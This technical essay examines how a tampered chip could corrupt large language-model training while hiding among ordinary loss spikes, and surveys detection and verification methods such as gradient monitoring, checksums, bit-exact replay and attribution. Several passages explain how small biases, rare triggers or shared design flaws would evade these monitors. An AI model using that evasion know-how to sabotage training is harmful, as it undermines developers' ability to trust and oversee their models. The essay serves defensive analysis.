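A trojan's effects would appear among the problems that large training runs already have, and loss spikes are the most conspicuous of these. When Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, in 2022, the loss spiked roughly 20 times, according to *COPUS* (2026). *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports dozens of spikes. After each spike, Google's engineers went back to a checkpoint, a saved state of the run, from about 100 steps before it. They skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, including those the model had seen just before and during the spike, and the spike did not return.

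The engineers also fed the skipped batches to the model again later and saw no spike, so the data alone could not have caused the original spike. Molybog and colleagues conclude that the batches were harmful only when combined with the state of the run at that moment.

The test leaves other explanations open. A temporary hardware error would also have disappeared after the restart. Even a trojan triggered by certain numbers might not have activated again, because the numbers a chip processes depend on the weights as well as the data, and the weights had changed.

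Molybog and colleagues at Meta saw similar spikes in a 546-billion-parameter model. They used GPUs, whereas Google had used its own TPU chips, and their software and data were different too. A flaw or trojan in one chip design is therefore unlikely to explain both sets of spikes. Size seemed to matter more. Meta's 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and its 30- and 7-billion-parameter models had no such spikes.

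### How Adam turns a quiet period into a spike

Molybog and colleagues blame the Adam optimizer for the loss spikes. Adam's update is η·m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate, m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square, and ε is a small constant, which Meta set to 10⁻⁸. In the largest model, the gradients of some early layers fell below ε, so those layers almost stopped changing.

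Suppose a weight's gradient has been 10⁻¹⁰ for a long time. Then m and √v are also about 10⁻¹⁰, and the weight moves by 1% of the learning rate η per step. If one unusual batch produces a gradient of 10⁻⁶, m rises to 10⁻⁷ and √v to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ under Meta's settings, so the weight moves by 43% of η.

When this happens throughout a layer, all its weights move by similar amounts, regardless of the size of their gradients. That is a poor direction for lowering the loss, so the loss rises, the gradients grow further and the next step does more damage. Most spikes in Meta's run faded within about a dozen steps, once the gradients varied enough for Adam to work normally again. The theory also explains why skipping batches helped Google, since doing so removed the rare batch that started the spike.

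Around two of the spikes, the early layers' gradients began to grow one step before the loss did, as the theory predicts. But Molybog and colleagues did not repeat the run with a different optimizer, which they say would be needed to confirm that Adam was responsible.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, found that Adam can cause spikes even on the simple loss θ²/2. As θ approaches its best value, the gradients shrink and so does v, which makes the ratio η/√v larger. Training becomes unstable when this ratio passes

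2 × (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9) = 38,

where 0.9 is the share of m that Adam keeps at each step. In their experiments, the ratio reached about 38 just before each spike, whatever the learning rate. The gradients then start to grow, but v keeps falling for a while because they are still smaller than the older gradients in the average. Adam therefore takes larger steps just when it should take smaller ones.

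Keeping a smaller share of v at each step reduced the spikes, which fits the results from faulty chips. This also suggests how a trojan could cause spikes that look like ordinary instability. If it made v too small, as truncation can, the ratio would reach its limit sooner.

Bai and colleagues observed the same mechanism in transformers, but *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still lists the cause of loss spikes in the largest runs as an open problem.

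### Scores that keep growing

Attention scores can also grow until training becomes unstable. Very large scores put nearly all the attention on one token, so a small change in the network's weights can suddenly switch it to another. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that in a trial, a 53-billion-parameter model trained with the Muon optimizer soon had scores above 1,000, and that scores of this size usually lead to instability, including large spikes.

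Kimi's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest score S in each attention head after every update. If S is above 100, it multiplies the weights that produce the queries and keys by √(100/S). If S is 400, this halves both sets of weights, which cuts the score to a quarter, or 100.

The Kimi team trained Kimi K2, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The published loss curve is unsmoothed and shows every step except those at the very beginning. The largest attention scores quickly reached the limit of 100 and came down on their own after about 30% of the run. The team credits QK-Clip for the stability. The smaller trial supports this, but it does not prove that the full model would have had spikes without QK-Clip.

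A limit on scores can also hide an arithmetic problem. In the 450-million-parameter FlashAttention run, rounding errors had driven the scores into the tens of thousands. QK-Clip would have kept the scores down without correcting the arithmetic.

The network's last layer has a similar weakness. It gives every possible next token a score, and Adam tends to make all these scores drift together. As in attention, a shift shared by all the scores is harmless in exact arithmetic, but in BF16 it can erase the differences between them. For example, if scores of 0.25 and 0.75 both drift up by 256, they both round to 256.

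Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, use the term "time-bomb" spike for a loss that looks healthy for most of the run, then rises and does not recover. To provoke one, they trained 28-million-parameter models at a very high learning rate. The model with its last layer entirely in BF16 failed first, and one in mixed precision failed later. Training stayed stable with the last layer in FP32, although the scores still grew. Switching that layer from Adam to gradient descent with momentum also prevented the failure.

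### Outliers in FP8 training

FP8 training has trouble with outliers, which are values far larger than the rest. Many language models produce them through a step called SwiGLU, which multiplies two weighted sums of the same inputs. *PowLU* (2026) points out that when both sums are large and nearly equal, the output approaches the square of either one. Two sums near 10 then give about 100, but two sums near 30 give about 900, which exceeds the E4M3 format's maximum of 448.

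Scaling the numbers before rounding does not always prevent this. One common method, which *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) describes, chooses the scale from values seen in earlier steps, so a sudden outlier can still exceed the range.

The damage may take a long time to appear. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) cites an experiment in which 7-billion-parameter Llama models began to diverge after 200 billion tokens of FP8 training. *Apertus* (2025) describes a similar delay in training an open 8-billion-parameter language model. The developers switched to FP8 after about 8 trillion tokens, which made training 26% faster. The loss immediately rose by about 0.01. Training then ran stably for 300 billion tokens before the loss rose much more, and the team went back to the earlier state and gave up FP8 for that run.

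The first increase was visible only because the arithmetic changed mid-run. A trojan active from the first step would cause no such jump in the curve.

### From no spikes to hundreds

The technical reports *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *InfiX-V1* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026) all describe runs with loss spikes, so smooth curves like Kimi K2's have not become the norm. *K2-Horizon* comes from a university in Abu Dhabi and has no connection with Kimi.

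| Largest model | Parameters | Training tokens | Spikes and rollbacks | Explanation or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi K2* | 1.04 trillion | 15.5 trillion | No spikes | QK-Clip |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | Recurring spikes, no count given | Outliers, made worse by routing |
| *InfiX-V1* | 210 billion | 13.4 trillion | Some spikes, no rollbacks | Low precision and outliers |
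| *K2-Horizon* | 375 billion | 15.1 trillion | 376 spikes, 40 rollbacks | Possibly a constant learning rate |

The counts are not strictly comparable because the Kimi team does not state what it would have counted as a spike. The K2-Horizon team counted one whenever the loss rose above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. In the first half of that team's run, half of the spikes that remained in the final history lasted four steps or fewer.

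All four are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. DeepSeek found that its spikes always coincided with outliers in the expert layers. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only briefly. The team then limited the values inside SwiGLU and, after a spike, temporarily let the router choose experts using slightly older weights. Both measures worked, but DeepSeek writes that it does not fully understand why.

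The InfiX-V1 team traced most of its spikes to specific causes. Early training had noticeably more spikes when the team calculated token positions in BF16. BF16 also rounded close routing scores to the same value, which could send a token to the wrong expert, and was too imprecise to count each expert's tokens exactly. The team moved these calculations to FP32. Later spikes coincided with outliers in the last few layers, so the team capped the values there at 16.

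The K2-Horizon runs amount to a larger version of Google's batch test. The 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same batches in the same order, but the smaller had 509 spikes and the larger 105. The team suspects that spikes continued late into training because it never lowered the learning rate during this stage, but did not test that explanation. Its largest model also used BF16 and FlashAttention together, so rounding is another possible cause.

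### When restarting is routine

Developers now automate much of their response to spikes. Every 30 minutes, a monitor checked the loss of the largest K2-Horizon model and restarted the run from a recent checkpoint if the loss had stayed too high for ten steps in a row. DeepSeek's software also rolls back automatically. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes software, used for a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, that skips the affected update and puts its data in a later batch. These systems act before anyone knows the cause of a spike, so they would respond to one caused by tampering in the same way.

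In the K2-Horizon run, the loss jumped from 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. Six restarted attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked again within a few steps of it. Training got past this point only after the run returned to step 196,000. Soon afterwards, the run restarted more than 40 times from a single checkpoint until the team went back to an earlier one. The monitor deliberately has no limit on repeated restarts, because they alert an engineer, who then decides how far to go back.

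Spikes that recur at the same step suggest a repeatable cause, whereas the defective GPU at ByteDance caused spikes at different steps. But a trojan shared by all the chips would also be repeatable, given the same weights and data. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint changes the model's weights at the difficult step, so it could remove the trigger without revealing it.

DeepSeek and the InfiX-V1 team investigated their recurring spikes, so an attacker could not count on developers ignoring them. But a cap on outliers would also suppress any that a tampered chip produced. The size of a spike may not reveal tampering either. When Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults into the forward pass, they could not distinguish the resulting small spikes from normal ones by the loss alone.

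There is also no normal rate of spikes against which extra ones would stand out. Within the K2-Horizon family, rollbacks per 100,000 steps ranged from about 0.1 for the 3.7-billion-parameter model to 13.8 in the first part of the largest run. An attacker who wanted to waste computing time could double a developer's rollbacks and stay within that range.

### No clean run to compare with

A new spike would stand out in a run as smooth as Kimi K2's. Spike detectors compare the loss with its own recent values, so they would not flag a loss that is slightly too high throughout. *EnergyCal* (2026), a study of spikes under Muon, also reports the final loss because its detector can miss a persistently high one.

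Judging the final loss requires knowing what it should have been. One way to find out is to repeat the run, which researchers have done with small models:

- For a 300-million-parameter model, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 in the final loss when the starting weights and data order both changed.
- For a 60-million-parameter model with ten different sets of starting weights, Altenbernd and colleagues report a spread of 0.006.
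- For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three different samples of data, *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports standard deviations between 0.0002 and 0.003, depending on the batch size.

The mildest FlashAttention failure raised the loss by 0.014. If the losses of healthy runs have a standard deviation of 0.008, two such runs typically differ by 0.008 × √2, or about 0.011, so one comparison would not reveal the damage. If the standard deviation is 0.003, the typical difference is about 0.004, and 0.014 would be suspicious. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers 50 runs of models with up to 410 million parameters, found that repeated runs usually train very similarly, although a few were outliers. *Straight to Zero* (2025) also found little variation, except at high learning rates, where some runs did not fully recover from spikes.

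Test scores are a less reliable guide. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly among 1.3-billion-parameter models, even when only the starting weights differed.

The largest runs are so expensive that developers rarely repeat them, but they can check them against scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller runs that predict the loss of a larger one. These predictions can be accurate enough to expose a problem. In *Training nGPT* (2026), the training curves of models with 4 to 30 billion parameters scaled almost perfectly, but the validation loss, measured on text outside the training data, began to deviate from the trend at 14 billion parameters. This had an ordinary cause. The dataset had only about 500 billion different tokens, so the larger models were trained on some of them more than once.

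Such a trend is useful only if little else changes. In the same experiments, changing the activation function changed the training loss by up to 1%, as much as a slow attack might. Scaling the loss curves before comparing them can also hide an error. Four K2-Horizon models had nearly identical curves only after the team divided each curve by its own final loss. If an error had raised one model's loss by 1% throughout, this division would have hidden the difference.

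Repeated runs and scaling laws both fail as checks if the comparison runs use the same tampered chips. Repeated runs would share the error and could agree closely with each other, and a scaling law fitted to small runs on those chips would include part of the damage in its prediction. The largest run might still depart from the trend, because a shared bias matters more in longer runs on more chips. The developer would then have to rule out causes like the repeated data in the nGPT runs before suspecting the hardware.

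## Tests that could separate tampering from numerical trouble

A developer who suspects the hardware has to test its arithmetic directly, because a loss curve cannot show whether a chip adds correctly. To prove sabotage, the developer would have to show that a result is wrong, that the chip caused the error and that somebody intended it. Arithmetic tests can detect the error and often show that the chip caused it, but they cannot show intent.

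### Monitoring the loss and the gradients

The test that needs the least extra work is tracking the loss and the size (norm) of the gradient, which large runs already do. It catches large errors. In the fault experiments by Altenbernd and colleagues, the gradient norm was about 2 in most runs, but some faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity. Some faults in the attention scores produced values between 3,000 and 3 × 10²⁰. Healthy scores change smoothly from step to step, so a jump like that is strong evidence of corruption. The researchers' software flags sudden changes in the gradient norm and in the size of Adam's updates, then repeats the latest step.

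Xia and colleagues compared several monitors on their billion-parameter Llama model. When each fault corrupted ten numbers, the final loss rose by 0.017 without protection. A detector for loss spikes did not reduce that rise, while the method of Altenbernd and colleagues reduced it to 0.011. When each fault corrupted 100,000 numbers, the unprotected run failed, but the same method kept the rise to 0.0054. The method worked better against large faults, which a patient attacker would avoid.

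Developers can also compare the weights that different machines hold, since all copies should be identical. This catches a machine whose copy has gone wrong, but not a wrong gradient that has already entered the average, because every machine then applies the same wrong update.

A small bias present from the first step causes no sudden change and no disagreement between copies, so all of these monitors would miss it.

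### Repeating a calculation on the same design

A more direct test is to do the calculation twice. *TrainSDC* does this for the queries and keys in attention, where faults are hardest to notice from outside. The software repeats every step that produces the queries and keys, using the same inputs and weights, then reduces each result to a 128-bit fingerprint and reports an error if the fingerprints differ. In the experiments, this caught every fault that directly corrupted the queries or keys.

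The method assumes that a fault is transient and will not affect both calculations in the same way. Even ordinary defects can violate this assumption, and some of ByteDance's faulty GPUs repeated the same mistake every time. Repeating the step on a second GPU would catch those defects, but an error built into the design would produce the same wrong answer on both GPUs, so the fingerprints would match.

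For the rest of the forward pass, *TrainSDC* measures how much the signal grows or shrinks through a layer on each GPU and compares that figure with the median of the other GPUs. It raises an alarm if one GPU deviates far more than usual and at least 1.5 times as much as the GPU with the next-largest deviation. An error shared by all the GPUs moves every figure and the median together, so no GPU stands out.

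Xia and colleagues measured a total overhead of 1.65% for Llama 3.2-1B and 6.76% for Qwen3-0.6B. They saw one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. When faults corrupted ten numbers at a time, the two checks together caught 43% of forward-pass faults in the Llama model and 41% in the Qwen model. With 100,000 corrupted numbers, they caught 86% and 78%.

Repeating a calculation can reveal more if the developer changes the inputs in a way that has a known effect on the answer. For example, multiplying every input by 2 changes the exponents but not the fraction bits, and the correct result differs only by a power of two unless a number leaves the format's range. A trojan that responds to one exact bit pattern would probably act in only one of the two calculations.

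On a chip that truncates or rounds to nearest, reversing the signs of all the products and the running sum should exactly reverse the sign of the result. AMD's MI300X, which rounds down, gives −0.25 in the earlier example but 0 when the signs are reversed. This test can expose an upward or downward bias without trusted hardware, but not a bias toward zero, which affects both signs equally.

### Checksums on matrix products

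A checksum can test a large matrix product with far less work than repeating it. The method relies on the identity

(eᵀA)B = eᵀ(AB),

where eᵀ is a row of ones, so that eᵀA contains the sum of each column of A. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its column sums are 62 and 72. The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and multiplying them by B also gives 62 and 72. If the chip had returned 51 instead of 50, the second sums would have been 73 and 72.

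A second checksum, which multiplies the rows by 1, 2, 3 and so on before adding them, can locate a single error. Here it would be off by 2 while the plain checksum is off by 1, and the ratio 2/1 places the error in the second row. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the product needs about 69 billion multiplications, while the extra row needs only about 17 million.

On a real chip, the two sides differ slightly because of rounding, so the software needs a tolerance. The usual formula multiplies the length of each sum by the format's relative rounding error, and is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026) points out that the result is about 32 for sums of 4,096 terms in BF16. Khosla therefore measured the differences in 20,000 fault-free products on one Nvidia T4 and chose a tolerance that should cause one false alarm per million products.

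With that tolerance, the checksum caught 304 of 400 flips of a single exponent bit, or 76%, below the 90% target Khosla had set before collecting any data. It caught nothing in 600 tests with flips in the three lowest fraction bits, where each flip changed a number by one, two or four ulps.

The tolerance can be tighter if it depends on the data. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) calculates it from the average and spread of the numbers in each matrix. In BF16, the tolerance was still 48 to 158 times the actual rounding error. The checksum caught every flip in the top five exponent bits, with no false alarms, and slowed matrix multiplication on Huawei's Ascend chips by an average of 11.98%.

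Gao and colleagues also found that software can detect errors about a thousand times smaller if it checks the sum while it is still in the FP32 accumulator. That would help against a tampered accumulator, but the check would miss a trojan in the rounding to BF16, which the chip does afterward.

Averaging many checksums can expose a bias that is too small to detect in one. Suppose a chip makes each of 4,096 outputs 0.001 ulp too high on average, and all the outputs have the same ulp. Their sum is about 4 ulps too high, but ordinary rounding errors typically move it by about 18 ulps, so a single check can't reveal the bias. If the software keeps the sign of each difference and averages over about 500 such sums, the bias stands out clearly. Standard checksums discard the sign because they only test whether a difference is too large. Averaging also fails to detect a bias toward zero when positive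 and negative outputs enter the same sum, because the bias cancels.

Ma and colleagues tried checksums in FP32 on 15 machines with real hardware faults and found errors on only one. According to Khosla, they attributed this to errors too small to exceed the tolerance. Altenbernd and colleagues think the faults were probably outside the matrix units, where this kind of checksum does not apply. A better tolerance would help detect a trojan whose errors are too small, but not one outside the matrix units.

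### Why untampered chips disagree

To catch an error that all chips of one design share, the developer needs to run the calculation on a chip of a different design. Another vendor's chip is an obvious choice, although both vendors might use the same factory or buy circuit blocks from the same supplier.

Disagreement between chips is not enough to show tampering, because untampered chips also disagree. They often do so because they add the terms of a sum in different orders. In FP32, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves the sum unchanged, but adding the two ones first gives 16,777,218. Chips and software libraries divide long sums differently to keep the chips' circuits busy, so the last bits of the results differ.

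*Hawkeye* reports that the sum of four FP16 products (65,504, 0.001, −65,504 and 0.001) was 0 on an Nvidia L40S and 0.0020 on an A100. Khattak and Mikaitis found that the matrix units of these two chips treat FP16 identically, so the software probably added the products in a different order. A mismatch between two chips is therefore not even good evidence that their circuits differ.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, list what determines the bits of a matrix product. The order of addition matters most. The result also depends on the precision of the partial sums, where the software rounds to the output format, and whether the chip rounds once or twice when it multiplies and adds. Even a driver update can change the result, because the driver sometimes translates the program for the chip when the program loads. They cite measurements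 on a 7-billion-parameter model in BF16, whose accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points with the batch size and the number and generation of GPUs.

### Making results comparable

One response is to accept small differences. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, ran the same models on four types of Nvidia GPU and measured how far each operation's results normally differ. The resulting thresholds were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than worst-case bounds from rounding theory. The researchers then simulated attacks by adding small errors after each operation to change a model's answer. Up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded under the worst-case bounds, but none succeeded under the measured thresholds, even when these were made three times looser.

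Those attacks had to change the answer to a single input. A trojan in training could instead let errors accumulate over many steps, each far smaller than the normal difference between GPUs, so a tolerance for each operation would not prevent it.

The alternative is to make honest chips agree on every bit. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, wrote a library called RepOps that always adds the terms of a sum in the same order. Different outputs can still be computed in parallel, so the chip does not lose all its speed. If two companies train the same model this way and get different results, a third party can find the error without repeating the run:

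1. Both companies supply fingerprints of the model at regular intervals. The referee finds the first interval in which they differ.
2. The companies repeat that part of the run with more frequent fingerprints until they reach a single training step.
3. They supply fingerprints of every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first one with the same inputs but different outputs.
4. The referee recomputes that operation.

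With 20 saved points at each level, the companies repeat less than 6% of the run. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The procedure identifies the wrong result as long as one company is honest and its hardware works. If both use chips with the same trojan, there is no dispute to investigate. Arun and colleagues therefore say the companies should be ones unlikely to suffer related faults.

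*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) allows different orders of addition but removes their effects. The trainer and the auditor both compute in FP64 and round to FP32 after each layer. Their FP64 results differ only in the last digits, which the rounding usually removes. But if a number lies almost halfway between two FP32 values, one GPU may round up and the other down. The trainer records which way it rounded numbers near the halfway point, and the auditor copies that direction where the two would otherwise disagree. This gave identical models on three types of Nvidia GPU.

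If a trojan biased the rounding on the trainer's chip, the record of rounding directions would contain the biased choices, and the auditor could end up copying them. Srivastava and colleagues think it unlikely that a dishonest trainer could plant a chosen backdoor by picking rounding directions. In honest runs, pairs of GPUs needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, so thousands would indicate a problem.

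*Hawkeye* instead leaves the original run unchanged and simulates the GPU's matrix unit in software on an ordinary processor. The simulation matched the GPU's output bit for bit on 100,000 random products of small matrices.

| Method | What it adds to a run or an audit | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| *TAO* | A measured tolerance for each operation | 0.3% slower inference for Qwen3-8B in FP32 |
| *Verde* (RepOps) | A fixed order of addition | 67% longer training for a 1-billion-parameter Llama on an A100, 374% on a T4 |
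| Srivastava and colleagues | FP64 arithmetic and a record of rounding directions | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor, and about 20 MB per step for a small GPT-2 |
| *Hawkeye* | A software imitation of the chip | 41 to 53 seconds for one product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices |

In a search for an arithmetic trojan, the type of arithmetic a method uses matters as much as its overhead. RepOps uses FP32, because Nvidia's GPUs follow the IEEE standard in that format, and supports only one GPU per run. The method of Srivastava and colleagues needs FP64. Large models train mostly in BF16, FP8 or FP4 on matrix units, which neither method checks. A developer who switched to either method might therefore avoid a trojan in the matrix unit without detecting it.

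*Hawkeye* tests the low-precision circuits, but only on Nvidia chips and only for matrix products. It also requires the order in which the software library combined the pieces of a long sum. Yang and colleagues recovered that order for cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed matrix library, and wrote a substitute that matches it in every bit on the H100, GB200 and GB300. They exclude one case, where they found a bug in cuBLAS. Their substitute runs on the same GPUs, so it would reproduce a trojan's errors too. But combined with a software imitation of the chip, it could let an ordinary processor compute the exact result that a real training calculation should give.

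At least one of the largest training systems can already repeat its calculations exactly. Yang and colleagues describe how DeepSeek-V4's developers made every calculation repeatable. The developers replaced cuBLAS because it changes its method with the size of the matrices. In the backward pass, each part of the GPU now keeps its own partial sums, and the software adds these in a fixed order rather than as they finish. A developer with such a system can repeat any step from a saved state and treat a single different bit as a fault.

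### How many tests it takes

Without a bit-exact reference, a developer can look for a bias by comparing many of the chip's results with more precise ones and averaging the errors. Under round-to-nearest, the errors should be spread evenly between −½ and +½ ulp. Their variance is then 1/12, and the average of n independent errors has a typical size, or standard error, of 1/√(12n). A bias of b ulp stands out by z standard errors when

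b = z/√(12n), which gives n = z²/(12b²).

For b = 0.001 and z = 5, that is 2.1 million roundings. Five standard errors is a strict threshold, but it limits false alarms when a developer tests many chips and operations. With exactly 2.1 million roundings, the test would still miss a bias of this size about half the time. Doubling the number to about 4.2 million raises the chance of detection to 98%.

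A single product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices has 16.8 million outputs, enough to reveal a bias of 0.0004 ulp. It is harder to know what average error to expect. A chip that truncates is off by half an ulp on average without any tampering, and in FlashAttention, ties made rounding to nearest biased too. The developer therefore has to compare the measured bias with what an untampered chip would produce on the same data.

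A bit-exact reference removes that problem and needs far fewer tests. Suppose a trojan rounds one number in a thousand a full ulp too high, which produces the bias of 0.001 ulp. Averaging requires 2.1 million roundings to detect it, but with a bit-exact reference one mismatch is enough, and about 3,000 roundings will probably contain one.

The number 3,000 follows from a general rule. If an error appears on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of missing it in n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p.

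| Error | Tests needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of 0.1 ulp | 208 | Averaging, 5 standard errors |
| Bias of 0.01 ulp | 21,000 | Averaging, 5 standard errors |
| Bias of 0.001 ulp | 2.1 million | Averaging, 5 standard errors |
| Wrong on 1 input in a million | 3 million | 95% chance of one sighting |
| Wrong on one 32-bit pattern | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 95% chance of one sighting |
| Wrong on one 64-bit pattern | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 95% chance of one sighting |

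At *Hawkeye*'s speed of about 1.4 billion multiplications per second, the last search would take one processor about 1,200 years, even if every multiplication counted as an independent test. A large company could spread that work over thousands of processors. Extending the trigger to 128 bits would multiply the work by 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and make the search infeasible for anyone.

The rule also assumes that the test inputs come from the right range. Khattak and Mikaitis compared the A100 with an incomplete software model that lacked one of the chip's rules for extremely small numbers. The model was wrong on 0.006% of one set of 100,000 random inputs, but on none of another set drawn from a slightly different range. More tests from that second range might never have revealed the difference between the model and the chip.

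Someone who suspects a particular change can search for an input that would reveal it. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (Valpey, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes possible designs of Nvidia's matrix units as formulas. It then uses a solver, a program that finds values satisfying logical conditions, to look for inputs on which two designs give different answers. This method could test for a missing digit or a changed rounding rule with a handful of inputs, but it cannot find a change that nobody has described.

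### Replaying the run's own data

A developer who tests with numbers from the suspect run doesn't have to search for a trigger. If the trojan acted during training, those numbers must include its trigger, however rare it is among random numbers. The developer needs the saved weights, the batches in their original order, the random seeds and the exact software, and has to recompute the results on hardware without the trojan.

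*Hawkeye* is too slow to recompute an entire large training run. Gao and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4, which would take one processor about 240 million years at *Hawkeye*'s speed. But a small error must affect many calculations to matter, so checking a sample can reveal it. An error confined to a few calculations would have to be very large, and the monitors would have a good chance of catching it. If every step is biased, checking a single recorded matrix product might be enough to detect the bias. If one product in a million is wrong, the developer needs to check about 3 million chosen at random. For 4,096 × 4,096 products, that would take a thousand processors less than two days.

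The choice of steps also matters, because a sample from the last week of training would contain nothing unusual if the trojan acted only early on. A developer who saves only the final model cannot go back and check the earlier steps.

Replay also has to start from clean software. If a GPU and a trusted processor give different results, the cause could be a compiler, a library bug or malware like fast16, which spread to neighboring computers to falsify repeat calculations too. The developer can narrow down the cause by running the single failing instruction on an isolated machine with freshly installed software. If several chips of the same model still give the wrong answer, judged by the chip's documented rules or an earlier version of the chip, the fault is almost certainly in the design or its manufacture.

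### The Pentium division bug

In 1994, Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, noticed that his new computer gave slightly wrong results when he added up the reciprocals of certain prime numbers. He spent months ruling out causes other than the processor. Other computers with Intel's Pentium processor made the same mistake, while an older one with Intel's 486 gave the correct result.

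The Pentium divided numbers using a table built into the chip, and five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0 instead. Most divisions never used these entries, but those that did could be wrong from about the fifth significant digit. In the best-known example, the Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and returned 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

This error was shared across chips and depended on the data, as an arithmetic trojan's would be. Repeating a division on the same Pentium, or on another with the flaw, gave the same answer. Intel estimated that the bug affected one random division in 9 billion, so a tester would have needed about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of seeing it. Nicely found it because his own work happened to include numbers that triggered it. In BF16 he would probably have seen nothing, since the error in the example is about a hundredth of a BF16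 ulp and would usually disappear in rounding.

Nicely's comparisons showed that the result was wrong and that the processor was responsible. He could not have learned from them whether someone at Intel had removed the table entries on purpose, because a sabotaged table with the same five gaps would have given exactly the same answers. Intel attributed the gaps to a mistake in preparing the table, and no evidence of malice has emerged.

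### What else attribution needs

Evidence of intent has to come from the chip's history and construction. A good starting point is an input that reliably produces a wrong answer, which the manufacturer can run through a simulation of the chip's design files, much as *LLM-PRISM* simulated faults in the H100. If the simulated design gives the right answer and several finished chips give the same wrong one, the chips differ from the design, and suspicion falls on the later stages of production. If the simulation also gives the wrong answer, the error was already in the design, and the records of who changed that part, when, and for what stated reason become important.

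Such an investigation depends on the manufacturer's cooperation, and the manufacturer may itself be the suspect. An outside laboratory can instead remove a chip's layers and photograph the circuits. Checking every transistor this way may be impossible, but a known wrong answer narrows the search to one kind of circuit. In 2024, decades after the Pentium's release, the engineer Ken Shirriff examined its division table under a microscope. He found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and concluded that a mathematical mistake was a better explanation than the faulty script Intel had blamed.

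A multiplier has no ordinary need for a counter that waits for a certain number of operations, or for a stored pattern that it compares with incoming data, so finding either would be relatively strong evidence of sabotage. fast16's check for the density of compressed uranium was evidence of this kind, since no innocent purpose explains it. An error would also be suspicious if it appeared in the chips delivered to one customer but not in chips of the same model elsewhere, although the manufacturer might have revised the design between shipments. A shorter accumulator or a different rounding rule is much weaker evidence, since untampered chips differ in both.

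Even a complete comparison with the design files might not show whether someone tampered with the hardware. The swapped adder wires in the attack by Heidary and Joardar leave the sums correct at first, so an inspector who compared what the two circuits calculate would find no difference. When the adder later failed, the damage would look like ordinary wear.
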